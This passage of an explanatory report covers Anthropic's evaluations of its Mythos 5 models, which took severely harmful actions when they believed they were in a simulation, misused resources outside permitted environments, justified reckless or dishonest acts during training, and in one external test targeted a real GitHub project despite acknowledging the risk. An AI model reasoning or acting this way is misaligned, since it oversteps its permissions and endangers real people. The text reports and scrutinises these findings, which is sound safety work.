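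The absolute rates are probably too high, because an automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour. Anthropic doesn't know how often similar conditions, such as an impossible task with unclear permissions, arise in ordinary use. The newer models took severely harmful actions only when they said they were in a simulation. That belief was true, and nobody was hurt. If the simulation was easy to recognise, their evidence supported the belief as well. The test therefore shows what the models are willing to do once they conclude that nothing is real, but gives less evidence of how often they would reach that conclusion wrongly.

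A later test included resources that would have helped with routine tasks but were outside the permitted environment. According to Exame's *A Anthropic tentou fazer o Claude quebrar as regras* (2026), Mythos 5 misused them in 25.8% of scenarios and Mythos 5.1 in 12.7%, compared with 0.6–1.6% for Mythos 5.2 and the Claude 5.5 series. Stating the rules explicitly reduced attempts to reach these resources. These figures are not estimates of how often the models do this in everyday use either.

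### Where the bias may have come from

Anthropic did not find a single cause. One possible cause is that many of the tasks on which Claude models train are simulations, so a model that assumes it is in one will usually be right during training. It may then keep assuming this when it is false, like the rescue robot that expected miners in shaft A because they were nearly always there in its makers' mine.

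In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model justified reckless or dishonest acts on the grounds that a website or application was simulated, which was true. These episodes became less common as training went on, so training does not seem to have rewarded them consistently. But treating anything as allowed in a simulation is dangerous when a system can't reliably tell what is simulated.

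Anthropic thinks that removing certain impossible tasks from Mythos 5's training was a mistake that probably made matters worse. A legitimate obstacle blocked each task, and the model could earn a reward only by accepting failure. Anthropic trained one version with these tasks and one without. It released the version without them because it suspected that the tasks made the model lazy, and its employees found that version more usable. In a later experiment, extra training on such tasks lowered the average score for biased reasoning to about 2.8, on a scale from 1 (best) to 10, compared with about 4.1 for the released Mythos 5.

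### Outside scrutiny

Nearly all of this evidence comes from Anthropic, which built the models. Anthropic reports that its researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief. It has engaged METR, an independent evaluation organisation, to investigate. The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude* describes an extendable eight-week agreement that gives METR access to further transcripts and to employees.

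METR's findings on the four incidents do not yet appear to be public. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on an internal company report, under an earlier arrangement with less access. METR's longer report of November 2026 covers how Anthropic uses AI in its own research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that this report is separate from the investigation of the hacking incidents.

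Some outside criticism is more about responsibility than about what the models believed. In SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’*, the lawyer Ilia Kolochenko argues that a criminal complaint from a victim would require prosecutors to investigate, and that AI companies that use such incidents for marketing are "playing with fire".

The closest thing to an independent check on the false-belief explanation is a separate incident in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that the institute found the model often acknowledged the risk to real people and still went ahead.
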